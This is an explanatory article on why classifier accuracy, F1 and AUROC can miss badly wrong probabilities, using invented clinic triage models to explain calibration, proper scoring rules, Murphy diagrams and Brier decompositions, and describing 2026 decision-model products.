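# Why accurate yes-or-no classification does not guarantee good probabilities

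## Labels, scores and probabilities: what a classifier gives you

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Spam filters, fraud detectors and the software that picks out abnormal medical scans are examples, and many of them have only two categories, yes and no. Most classifiers first compute a number, often between 0 and 1, and use it to choose the answer. People tend to read this number as the probability that the answer is yes. But a model may give more correct answers than other models and still attach worse probabilities to its answers.

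The difference matters in screening, where a model processes many cases so that people need to look at only a few. A clinic might leave a patient's message until Monday because the model gave it a 2% chance of being urgent. That policy is reasonable if about 2% of such messages are urgent, but dangerous if 20% are.

### One case, from input to label

Suppose a clinic's patients write in through an online form. A small language model reads each message, and a nurse calls back straight away if the model flags it as urgent. One patient writes that their chest has felt tight since the morning and feels worse on the stairs. The model gives the message a score of 0.7. The clinic has set its threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as a yes, at 0.5, so the message gets a yes. This yes or no, with no degree of confidence, is the hard label. If the threshold were 0.8, the same message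 would get a no.

The user chooses the threshold, which is not part of what the model has learned. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people keeping a default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. They imagine a model that gives every faulty case a score of 0.40 and every sound case a score of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, this model classifies every case correctly, but with a threshold of 0.50 it labels every faulty case as sound.

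### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose the clinic tries the model on 100 messages, and a doctor who reads all of them finds 10 urgent. The share of positive cases, here 10%, is the base rate. The model flags 12 messages, and 8 of those are among the doctor's 10. A table of these counts is a confusion matrix:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label: yes | 8 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
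| Model's label: no | 2 (false negatives) | 86 (true negatives) |

Four common measures come straight from its cells.

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (8 + 86) / 100 = 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive: 8 / 12 = 67%.
- Recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags: 8 / 10 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73.

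Accuracy is a poor guide when positives are rare. A program that answered no to every message would be 90% accurate here and find no urgent patient. Precision and recall are more informative, but improving one usually worsens the other, since a lower threshold catches more urgent messages and also lets in more false alarms. Their relative importance depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Husain and Saha contrast criminal trials, which set a high bar to spare the innocent, with cancer screening, which may accept more false alarms to miss fewer tumours. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight and leaves out true negatives.

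All four are threshold measures, which use only the hard labels. They count an urgent message scored 0.51 the same as one scored 0.99, so they can miss badly wrong probabilities.

### Measuring the order of the scores

Discrimination is how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

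Suppose two urgent messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an urgent message with one of the others. The urgent message has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The imaginary model with scores of 0.40 and 0.10 has an AUROC of 1, even though it identifies no urgent messages at the default threshold.

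The area under the precision-recall curve, often written AUPRC, is a similar measure. The curve plots precision at each level of recall, and the area under it is roughly the average precision as one works down the list from the highest score. AUPRC doesn't use true negatives, which makes it popular where positives are rare. Random scores give an AUPRC of about the base rate, so a value of 0.5 is weak when half the cases are positive but strong when one in a hundred is.

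### Measuring the probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Write p for the probability that the model states and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a positive case and Y = 0 for a negative one. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that it gives out. In words: collect all the messages with a probability of 0.7, and about 70% of them should be urgent. If only half are, the model is overconfident, because 0.7 lies closer to 1 than the observed frequency does. The imaginary model fails the definition too, since every case to which it gives 0.40 is faulty.

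Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. Nobody can look at the one message about a tight chest and tell whether its 0.7 was calibrated, because that patient either needed urgent care or did not. The Brier score and log loss work differently: each puts a penalty on every single forecast, and the evaluator then takes the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome y, the two penalties are

Brier: (p − y)²

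Log loss: −(y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p))

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the patient with the tight chest is an urgent case, the forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the Brier score and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 in log loss. If not, it scores 0.49 and 1.20. Lower is better on both, and both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty has to state the true probability.

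The Brier score and log loss differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a classifier gives a 0.99 probability that a message is urgent and it is not, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.61. At 0.999, the Brier score hardly changes, since it cannot exceed 1, while log loss rises to 6.91 and has no upper limit.

With more than two options the Brier score becomes a sum over all K of them:

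Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Say the clinic sorts messages into urgent, routine and administrative, and the model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the message is urgent, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. There is a trap here for anyone comparing published figures. Applied to a yes-or-no question, the sum counts the same error once for yes and once for no, so it comes out at exactly double the binary score.

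### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model ordinarily returns text, so a user who wants a probability needs some way of extracting one. One way is to read it off the answer tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and before a model writes one it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The user sets out the message and the question, gives each permitted answer a short code such as A or B, runs the model once and stops before it writes anything. The logits of the codes, z₁ to z_K, then become probabilities by the softmax formula:

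pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This means discarding every other token and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If a model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.20 on "No" and 0.20 on everything else, the renormalised probability of yes is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The amount of probability discarded depends on the model and the prompt. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, applied the method to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Before rescaling, the median share of probability on the permitted codes was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, so the method typically discarded very little in their set-up.

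The result can also depend on the wording and order of the options, which is a less visible problem. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes this bias for readouts of this kind. The clinic could list "not urgent" first instead of second and get a different number for the same patient. Some developers average the results over several orders, which requires more computation.

Another way is to ask the model for a probability. It writes "80%" or a short list of options with a number beside each. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, a public demonstration, lets visitors run and compare both methods on the same local model. The written number is generated text and need not match the probabilities of the answer tokens. It also takes longer to get, because the model has to produce it token by token. However, this method works with services that return only text. Almeida (2026), in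 *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls such estimates overconfident and inconsistent, but Almeida founded TypeSafe, a company that sells an alternative.

### Decision models

That alternative is the decision model, which returns probabilities over options fixed in advance instead of writing text. The first to attract wide notice was Jev, which TypeSafe released in mid-September 2026 as a "System One model". Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred "decision model", and that name has largely stuck. A user sends Jev a text or a record with one or more questions, which can be of three types. A yes/no question returns the probability of yes, a choice question returns a probability for every option, and a score question places the input on a scale of described levels.

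*Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) traces classification with language models to systems of 2018 and 2019 such as BERT, where researchers fitted a pretrained model with an output layer for categories. A cheap general-purpose version that needs no training for each new task spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef followed Jev within weeks. OpenAI released its Decisions API, with the same three question types, on 6 October (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026) and announced general availability on 22 October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). In October, decision models accounted for more than one in four AI requests on the router run by Vercel, a web-hosting company (Technopolis News, *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup*, 2026).

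Many of them work much like the answer-token method internally. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) distinguishes open models that read the ordinary output logits from those with a dedicated prediction head, a final layer that produces one logit per option. The difference can be small. In the models that Geuter and colleagues built, the head starts as an exact copy of the language model's own rows for the letters A to P, so before training it gives the same numbers as the plain letter readout. Training then adds a correction to the head and adjusts the model underneath. TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights or training recipe, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for Jev.

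Anyone who uses these outputs as probabilities should check what the maker means by them. Almeida explains "calibrated" as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. This concerns only the order of the scores, so it is weaker than the formal definition. A model that gives 0.99 to cases that are positive 70% of the time and 0.90 to cases that are positive 60% of the time would fit Almeida's description but be badly overconfident.

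For choice questions, Jev also returns a "confidence" figure, which is not a probability. Deußer and colleagues give the documented formula as (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p_max is the probability of the top one. A top probability of 0.7 becomes a confidence of 0.4 with two options and 0.6 with four.

The software around a model can also change the number. In the release by Geuter and colleagues, the serving code moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. If the model gave a patient a probability of 0.6, the clinic would receive 0.801, and moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would not change any labels.

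Probabilities in a choice question must sum to 1, so two correct options have to share the total. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) examines this problem. When more than one label can apply, as with a message that is urgent and also concerns a prescription, it is safer to ask a separate yes/no question about each label. Deußer and colleagues did this with a dataset of 28 emotions that can occur together.

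### Small models and why people screen with them

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. There is no official cutoff for a small model, but those that run on a phone, a laptop or a single modest server have between a few hundred million and about ten billion parameters. Some small models are decision models, but decision models can also be larger. Ollama (2026), whose software runs models on a user's own machine, offers decision models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, while Perplexity's Decider has 27 billion.

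Low cost is one attraction for screening, where every case must be read and most are negative. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a million messages of 300 tokens each, including instructions, would cost about $13. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) costs less than half as much per token. Speed is another attraction. Ollama measured an average of 91 milliseconds per decision when its 9-billion-parameter model played Pac-Man on a laptop.

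Privacy alone may lead a clinic to choose a small model, which can run on the clinic's own hardware, over a hosted one, which requires sending patients' messages to another company. NOT JEV runs models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in an ordinary web browser. The downloads range from 639 megabytes to 3 gigabytes, and the text a visitor enters never leaves the page.

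## Why yes-or-no measures cannot see wrong probabilities

Suppose the clinic is choosing between two models. Model S is small enough to run on the clinic's own computer, and model L is larger and runs on another company's servers. The clinic tests both on the same 1,000 messages, 100 of which a doctor has judged urgent. S labels more messages correctly and is slightly better at ranking urgent messages above the rest, but L gives better probabilities. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on unusual values.

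### Two models on 1,000 messages

Each model gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short. The last two columns show the total Brier and log loss penalties for each group of messages.

| Model | Stated probability | Messages | Urgent | Share urgent | Sum of squared errors | Sum of log penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.001 | 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 42.0 |
| S | 0.01 | 300 | 24 | 0.08 | 23.55 | 113.3 |
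| S | 0.98 | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 25.94 | 106.3 |
| S | 0.999 | 40 | 37 | 0.925 | 2.99 | 20.8 |
| L | 0.01 | 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 5.94 | 33.6 |
| L | 0.075 | 280 | 21 | 0.075 | 19.43 | 74.6 |
| L | 0.4875 | 80 | 39 | 0.4875 | 19.99 | 55.4 |
| L | 0.85 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 16.9 |

L's probability matches the observed frequency in every group, so L is calibrated. S is overconfident in every group, most of all in the third, where its probability is 0.98 but only 55% of the messages are urgent.

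At a threshold of 0.5, S flags the 100 messages in its top two groups. Of these, 70 are urgent, so S has 30 false alarms and 30 misses. It labels 940 of the 1,000 messages correctly, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. L flags only its top group, because its probability for the second group, 0.4875, is just below the threshold. Of the 40 messages it flags, 34 are urgent, so L has 6 false alarms and 66 misses. It labels 928 messages correctly, with a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.49.

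Much of the gap in F1 comes from the choice of threshold. If the clinic lowered L's threshold to 0.4, L would flag another 80 messages. Its F1 would rise to 0.66 and its accuracy would fall to 92.6%, both still below S's.

For AUROC there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair an urgent message with one of the others. Each of S's 37 urgent messages in the top group beats the 897 non-urgent messages in lower groups and ties with 3, which count half. Doing the same for the other groups gives

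37 × 898.5 + 33 × 883.5 + 24 × 732 + 6 × 297 = 81,750

and 81,750 / 90,000 = 0.908. The same count for L is 81,540, or 0.906. On a real test of this size a gap of 0.002 would be noise, but here the figures are exact by construction.

L has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score and log loss than S. The squared errors in S's third group, for example, add up to 33 × (0.98 − 1)² + 27 × 0.98² = 25.94. Before rounding, the squared errors total 58.48 for S and 50.45 for L, and the log penalties total 282.4 for S and 180.5 for L. Dividing these totals by 1,000 gives the Brier scores and log losses.

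| Measure | Model S | Model L | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 94.0% | 92.8% | S |
| F1 at 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.49 | S |
| AUROC | 0.908 | 0.906 | S |
| Brier score | 0.058 | 0.050 | L |
| Log loss | 0.28 | 0.18 | L |

Most of S's penalty comes from its two middle groups. They contain 24 urgent messages that S gave a 1% chance of being urgent and 27 harmless ones that it gave a 98% chance.

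### Labels keep only the side of the threshold

Threshold measures use scores only to determine which cases reach the threshold. So if the same cases reach it under two sets of scores, both sets get the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1, however much the scores differ.

Suppose a programmer changes only S's four scores, to 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. The new version flags the same 100 messages, so every threshold measure stays the same, including its accuracy of 94.0% and its F1 of 0.70. But it now gives a 48% chance of urgency to 600 messages of which 1% are urgent. Its Brier score is 0.235, four times that of the original, and its log loss is 0.66.

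### AUROC keeps only the order

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them, though people often treat it as a fuller test of the scores because it doesn't use a threshold.

A function g is strictly increasing if a > b always implies g(a) > g(b). Applying such a function to every score leaves all 90,000 comparisons unchanged, including ties, so AUROC cannot change. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the whole ROC curve also stays the same. The precision-recall curve also depends only on the order of the scores, so AUPRC cannot change either. The timid version of S is one such transformation of the original, and its AUROC is still 0.908. Dividing every score by 100 also leaves AUROC at 0.908, even though that version would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

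The function has to be *strictly* increasing, because a function that gives different scores the same value creates ties. If S gave its top two groups the same score, AUROC would fall from 0.908 to 0.903. The serving code that moves mid-range yes/no probabilities to one of two values also merges scores, so it can change AUROC.

Hospital data provide a real example of good ordering with poor probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients, using the public part of a large American dataset. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated, while those for white patients had almost no miscalibration. Only about a tenth of the patients were African American and about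 a tenth of patients died, so the sample is too small to generalise from, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a hospital that compared the two groups on AUROC alone would have worried about the predictions for white patients instead of those for African American patients.

### Very wrong probabilities can give the best possible labels

These measures ignore the size of the scores. Accuracy need not reveal wrong probabilities indirectly either, because a model can have wrong probabilities and still make the right decisions.

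If false alarms and misses count equally, the best label for a case is yes when its true probability is at least 0.5 and no otherwise. A model therefore only needs to put its estimate on the correct side of 0.5. The observed frequencies in S's four groups are 0.01, 0.08, 0.55 and 0.925. S assigns them probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.98 and 0.999, which are far off but on the same side of 0.5 as the observed frequencies. Giving each group a single label produces at least 6 + 24 + 27 + 3 = 60 mistakes, and S makes exactly 60, so correcting its probabilities could not improve its labels at this threshold.

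The errors start to matter when the threshold moves far enough. At 0.05, the 300 messages in the second group should be labeled yes, because 8% of them are urgent, but S gives them a probability of 0.01 and labels them no. At 0.6, the third group should be labeled no, but S labels it yes. S produces the best labels its groups allow only when the threshold is between 0.08 and 0.55. Flores and colleagues point out more generally that a model can support optimal decisions at one threshold while being miscalibrated everywhere else.

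Long before language models, machine learning researchers were puzzled that a classifier could be accurate yet give wrong probabilities. The simple Bayesian classifier, or naive Bayes, treats each feature of a case as separate evidence even when the features overlap. Suppose half of all messages are urgent, and two phrases are each four times as common in urgent messages as in others. If the phrases always occur together, the second adds no information, and a message with both has odds of 4 to 1 of being urgent, a probability of 0.80. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and gets 16 to 1, or 0.94. With five such phrases, it gets 1,024 to 1, or 0.999. It still chooses the correct label, because the true probability is also above 0.5.

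In *Beyond Independence*, Domingos and Pazzani (1996) used this distinction between classification and probability estimation to explain the success of naive Bayes. They proved that it gives optimal labels under far wider conditions than researchers had assumed. Double counting can still cause wrong labels. If the same message also contains a separate phrase that is eight times as common in non-urgent messages, the true odds are 4 to 8 and the label should be no. Naive Bayes counts the 4 twice, gets odds of 16 to 8, and labels the message yes.

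### Good probabilities guarantee good labels, but not the reverse

There is a theorem that connects the two kinds of quality, and it works in one direction only. Write η for the true probability that a case is positive, given what the model has to go on, and p for the model's estimate. Give each case a yes if p is at least 0.5. The excess error is the error rate of these labels minus the error rate of the labels one would get from η itself. Then

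excess error ≤ 2 E|p − η|

where E|p − η| is the average distance between estimate and truth. Nowak (2009), in *Plug-in Rules and the Histogram Classifier*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows.

1. Take a case with η = 0.6. The best label, yes, is wrong 40% of the time, and no is wrong 60% of the time. Choosing no therefore adds 0.2 to the chance of a mistake, which is twice the distance from 0.6 to 0.5. In general the wrong choice adds 2|η − 0.5|.
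2. The estimate leads to the wrong choice only if p and η are on opposite sides of 0.5. The distance between them is then at least the distance from η to 0.5, so the added chance of a mistake is at most 2|p − η|.
3. Where p and η are on the same side, the labels agree and nothing is added. Averaging over all cases gives the bound.

If the estimates are close to the truth on average, the labels must therefore be close to the best possible. The converse does not follow, because in step 3 cases with the right label add nothing to the excess error, however bad the estimate. Taking the observed frequency in each group as the truth, S's estimates are off by 0.055 on average, so the theorem allows an excess error of up to 0.11, but the actual excess error is zero. The timid version's estimates are off by 0.42 on average, so the theorem allows up to 0.85, and the actual excess error is again zero.

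Perfect labels guarantee only that p and η are on the same side of 0.5, so the two can still differ by up to 0.5. For example, if the input always determines the answer, η is either 0 or 1. A model that gives 0.499 when η is 0 and 0.501 when η is 1 labels every case correctly, but its probabilities are all off by 0.499.

L makes 72 mistakes and S makes 60, even though L's probabilities match the frequencies exactly. The theorem compares a model's labels with the best labels available from the same information, and 72 is the fewest mistakes that L's four groups allow. S makes fewer because it sorts the messages into groups that happen to be better for a threshold of 0.5, and calibration does not make up for that difference.

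The theorem also helps to explain why models tend to become good at labels before they become good at probabilities. Nowak says that "classification is easier than regression", where regression means estimating η everywhere. A classifier only has to find where η crosses 0.5. Mistakes are most likely near the crossing, but they add the least error there, because a case with η = 0.51 is almost a coin toss whichever label it gets. For any method whose estimates approach the truth as training data grow, the excess error shrinks faster than the root-mean-square error of the estimates. How much faster depends on the task, and the difference can be slight.

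### A forecaster can be calibrated and useless

Accuracy and AUROC are poor tests of calibration, but testing calibration alone also fails, because a program can pass without distinguishing urgent messages from the rest. A program that never reads the messages and gives every one the base rate, 0.10, is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 10% of them are urgent. Weather forecasters call this the climatological forecast. If it rains on 10% of days in June, the forecast is a 10% chance of rain every day that month.

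The program gives every message the same probability, so the clinic can't use it to decide whom to call first, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 and its log loss is 0.33, both worse than S's.

Calibration and discrimination are therefore separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. The timid version of S ranks messages well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its Brier score of 0.235 is worse than that of a program that ignores their content. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score, and splitting the score shows how much each contributes.

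### The Brier score averages over all thresholds

Accuracy and the Brier score may look like unrelated formulas, but accuracy is in fact one slice of what the Brier score adds up. To see this, let the threshold c take every value from 0 to 1. At each threshold charge c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. At c = 0.1, for instance, a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. These charges fit the threshold: if the probability of a yes is p, flagging the case has an expected cost of c(1 − p) and not flagging it (1 − c)p, and the two are equal when p = c. The Brier penalty is twice the total charge over all thresholds:

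(p − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ [c · 1(p > c, y = 0) + (1 − c) · 1(p ≤ c, y = 1)] dc

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as a yes makes no difference to the integral. We can check the formula for each value of y. If y = 0, only thresholds below p produce a false alarm, so the integral is 2∫c dc from 0 to p, which equals p². If y = 1, only thresholds from p upwards produce a miss, so the integral is 2∫(1 − c) dc from p to 1, which equals (1 − p)².

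Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a single method of comparison covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit the representation for yes-or-no events to Schervish and to earlier work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). Proper scoring rules differ in how much weight they put on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, so log loss penalizes S more heavily for its extreme scores. L's Brier score is 14% lower than S's, and its log loss is 36% lower.

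Ehm and colleagues also proposed plotting the average charge at each threshold. They called the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, and the line for one forecaster is its Murphy curve. In the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, which includes the factor of 2, the area under the curve is the Brier score. For the clinic's 1,000 messages the height at threshold c is

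2 × [c × false alarms + (1 − c) × misses] / 1,000

| Threshold c | S: false alarms, misses | S: height | L: false alarms, misses | L: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30, 30 | 0.060 | 306, 6 | 0.042 |
| 0.10 | 30, 30 | 0.060 | 47, 27 | 0.058 |
| 0.30 | 30, 30 | 0.060 | 47, 27 | 0.066 |
| 0.50 | 30, 30 | 0.060 | 6, 66 | 0.072 |
| 0.70 | 30, 30 | 0.060 | 6, 66 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 30, 30 | 0.060 | 0, 100 | 0.020 |

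S's curve is flat because S gives no scores between 0.01 and 0.98, so moving the threshold within that range changes none of its labels. L's labels do change, and its false alarms become rarer as the charge for each one rises. The curves cross at 0.15 and 0.60. S has the lower charge between those points and L does outside them, except for ties at the extreme ends.

At c = 0.5 both kinds of mistake count equally, and the height is the error rate, which is 6.0% for S and 7.2% for L. Comparing the models on accuracy uses only this point, which lies in the range where S does better.

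Researchers usually evaluate yes-or-no classifiers with measures that cannot detect wrong probabilities. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50% at both. AUROC was the most common at CHIL, which covers health care. The Brier score and log loss each had a share below 15%. These figures are approximate because they rely on a language model's reading of the papers, but the gap is large.

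Murphy curves of real forecasts also cross. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of whether a solar flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day. The Korean space weather agency's forecast and one from Trinity College Dublin had almost the same error rate, 27.3% and 27.5%. The Korean forecast was well calibrated, while the Dublin forecast was less well calibrated but discriminated better. The Dublin forecast did better at thresholds up to about 0.30 and the Korean one above 0.50. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log loss was infinite because it had at least once given a probability of zero to an outcome that then happened. A third forecast, from the American agency NOAA, had a lower curve than the Korean one at every threshold, so it was better than the Korean one for any user and on any proper scoring rule.

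AUROC can also be written as an average over thresholds, at least for a calibrated model, a result that Flores and colleagues attribute to the statistician David Hand. The weights come from the model's own scores. L gives 60% of the messages a score of 0.01, so the threshold 0.01 gets 60% of the weight. The heights of L's curve at its four scores are 0.018, 0.057, 0.0735 and 0.030, and their weighted average is 0.0338. Dividing by 4 × 0.1 × 0.9, where 0.1 is the base rate, gives 0.094, and 1 − 0.094 is L's AUROC of 0.906. The clinic does not choose these weights, and they would be different for another model. Hand and a co-author called this dependence "absurd". Dimitriadis and colleagues report a different interpretation of AUROC that weakens this criticism, but they still consider AUROC unsuitable as an overall measure of performance.

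The medical statistician Melissa Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score, by weighting all thresholds equally, includes some that no doctor would use. A clinic that would never wait for a 90% chance of an emergency before calling back has little reason to care that L does so well at 0.90. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging only over the plausible range. Between 0.05 and 0.20, the average height is 0.058 for L and 0.060 for S, so L's lead nearly disappears. Between 0.20 and 0.50, it is 0.068 for L and 0.060 for S, so a clinic sure to stay in that range would do better with S, even without correcting S's probabilities.

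## How to measure the quality of probabilities

To measure how good the probabilities are, the clinic needs a set of messages that a doctor has judged and every model's probability for each message. It should start with a proper scoring rule and then look at the popular calibration figures, which are easy to misread on their own.

### Score every forecast with a proper rule

Suppose the true probability that a message is urgent is η and the model states p. The expected Brier penalty is

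η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p = η, so the Brier score is proper. The expected log loss is lowest where its derivative, −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p), is zero, which again gives p = η.

Some natural-looking penalties fail this test, including the absolute difference between p and the outcome. If a message has an 8% chance of being urgent, a forecaster who states 0.08 has an expected penalty of 0.147, compared with 0.08 for one who states 0. A developer who tuned a screening model on absolute error would push small predicted risks to zero.

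Log loss penalizes an error of a given size more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, while the Brier score penalizes it equally everywhere. Stating 0.50 when the true probability is 0.57 adds 0.0049 to the expected Brier score, and so does stating 0.01 when the true probability is 0.08. In log loss, the first error adds 0.010 and the second adds 0.099, about ten times as much. The second error matters more to most screeners because a group that looks safe contains eight times as many urgent cases as predicted.

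Because log loss has no upper limit, rounding can make it infinite. If the clinic's software rounds S's probabilities to two decimals, 0.001 becomes 0.00. Six of the messages that S gave 0.001 are urgent, so its log loss becomes infinite, while its Brier score barely changes. Evaluators should score unrounded probabilities and disclose any minimum or maximum they impose. Dimitriadis and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another, so it makes sense to report both scores.

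### Compare the score with a base-rate forecast

Raw Brier scores look small when positives are rare. A program that gives every message the base rate as its probability of being urgent has a Brier score of 0.25 if half the messages are urgent, 0.09 if 10% are and 0.0099 if 1% are. S's score of 0.058 is better than this base-rate forecast when 10% of messages are urgent, but would be much worse than it at 1%. A skill score expresses this comparison as 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the base-rate forecast's score.

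| | Brier score | Skill | Log loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecast | 0.090 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Model S | 0.058 | 35% | 0.28 | 13% |
| Model L | 0.050 | 44% | 0.18 | 44% |

On log loss, S is only slightly better than a program that never reads the messages.

The test set must have the same mix of cases as the clinic's inbox. Developers often balance a test set so that half the cases are positive. This does not distort AUROC, but it makes a test of probabilities invalid. Suppose the clinic kept all 100 urgent messages and a random 100 of the other 900. Among the messages that L gave 0.075, all 21 urgent ones would remain, but only about 29 of the 259 others would. The urgent share of that group would rise from 7.5% to about 42%, so a calibrated model would look badly wrong.

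### Split the Brier score into three parts

L beats S on both rules, but the totals don't show why. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score. Put all messages with the same stated probability pₖ into one group. Write nₖ for the size of the group, oₖ for the share of it that is urgent, N for the number of messages and ō for the base rate. Then

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

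The Brier score can be split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the mean squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies spread around the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate, so it is the same for every model on a given test set.

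The formula follows from the algebra used to prove properness. Replacing η with oₖ gives a mean penalty of (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ) within each group. The second term, averaged over all groups, equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the oₖ around ō.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Model L | 0 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.050 |

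(The first row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) S separates urgent messages from the rest better than L does, and its Brier score is worse only because of its reliability term. The 60 messages that S gave 0.98 account for 86% of that term. If S had given the observed frequencies instead of its four probabilities, its Brier score would be 0.046, which is better than L's.

Murphy's formula groups cases with identical scores, but most real models give nearly every case a different score. When each group contains only one case, its observed frequency oₖ is always 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score, whatever the model. The usual remedy pools nearby scores into bins, but then the three terms no longer combine to give exactly the Brier score, and they change with the choice of bins.

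### Let the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice with a method they call CORP. It assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being positive. Under that assumption, isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. The algorithm is short:

1. Sort the cases by score and treat each one as a group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1.
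2. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the next group up, merge the two and compute their joint frequency.
3. Stop when the frequencies no longer fall anywhere.

In the AUROC example, the two urgent messages scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. From the lowest score to the highest, the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. No other non-decreasing set of probabilities has a lower Brier score or log loss on these messages.

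The Brier score is 0.166 for the original scores, 0.100 for the fitted probabilities and 0.240 for the base-rate forecast. Miscalibration is the amount by which fitting lowers the Brier score, 0.166 − 0.100 = 0.066. Discrimination is the difference between the Brier scores of the base-rate forecast and the fitted probabilities, 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140. The original Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base-rate forecast's Brier score, 0.066 − 0.140 + 0.240 = 0.166.

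This split is always exact, its components are never negative, and it works for any proper scoring rule. For both S and L, the observed frequencies already rise with the score, so the split gives the same Brier components as Murphy's formula. For log loss, the split is 0.113 − 0.156 + 0.325 for S and 0 − 0.145 + 0.325 for L. S again discriminates better but has the higher loss because it is miscalibrated.

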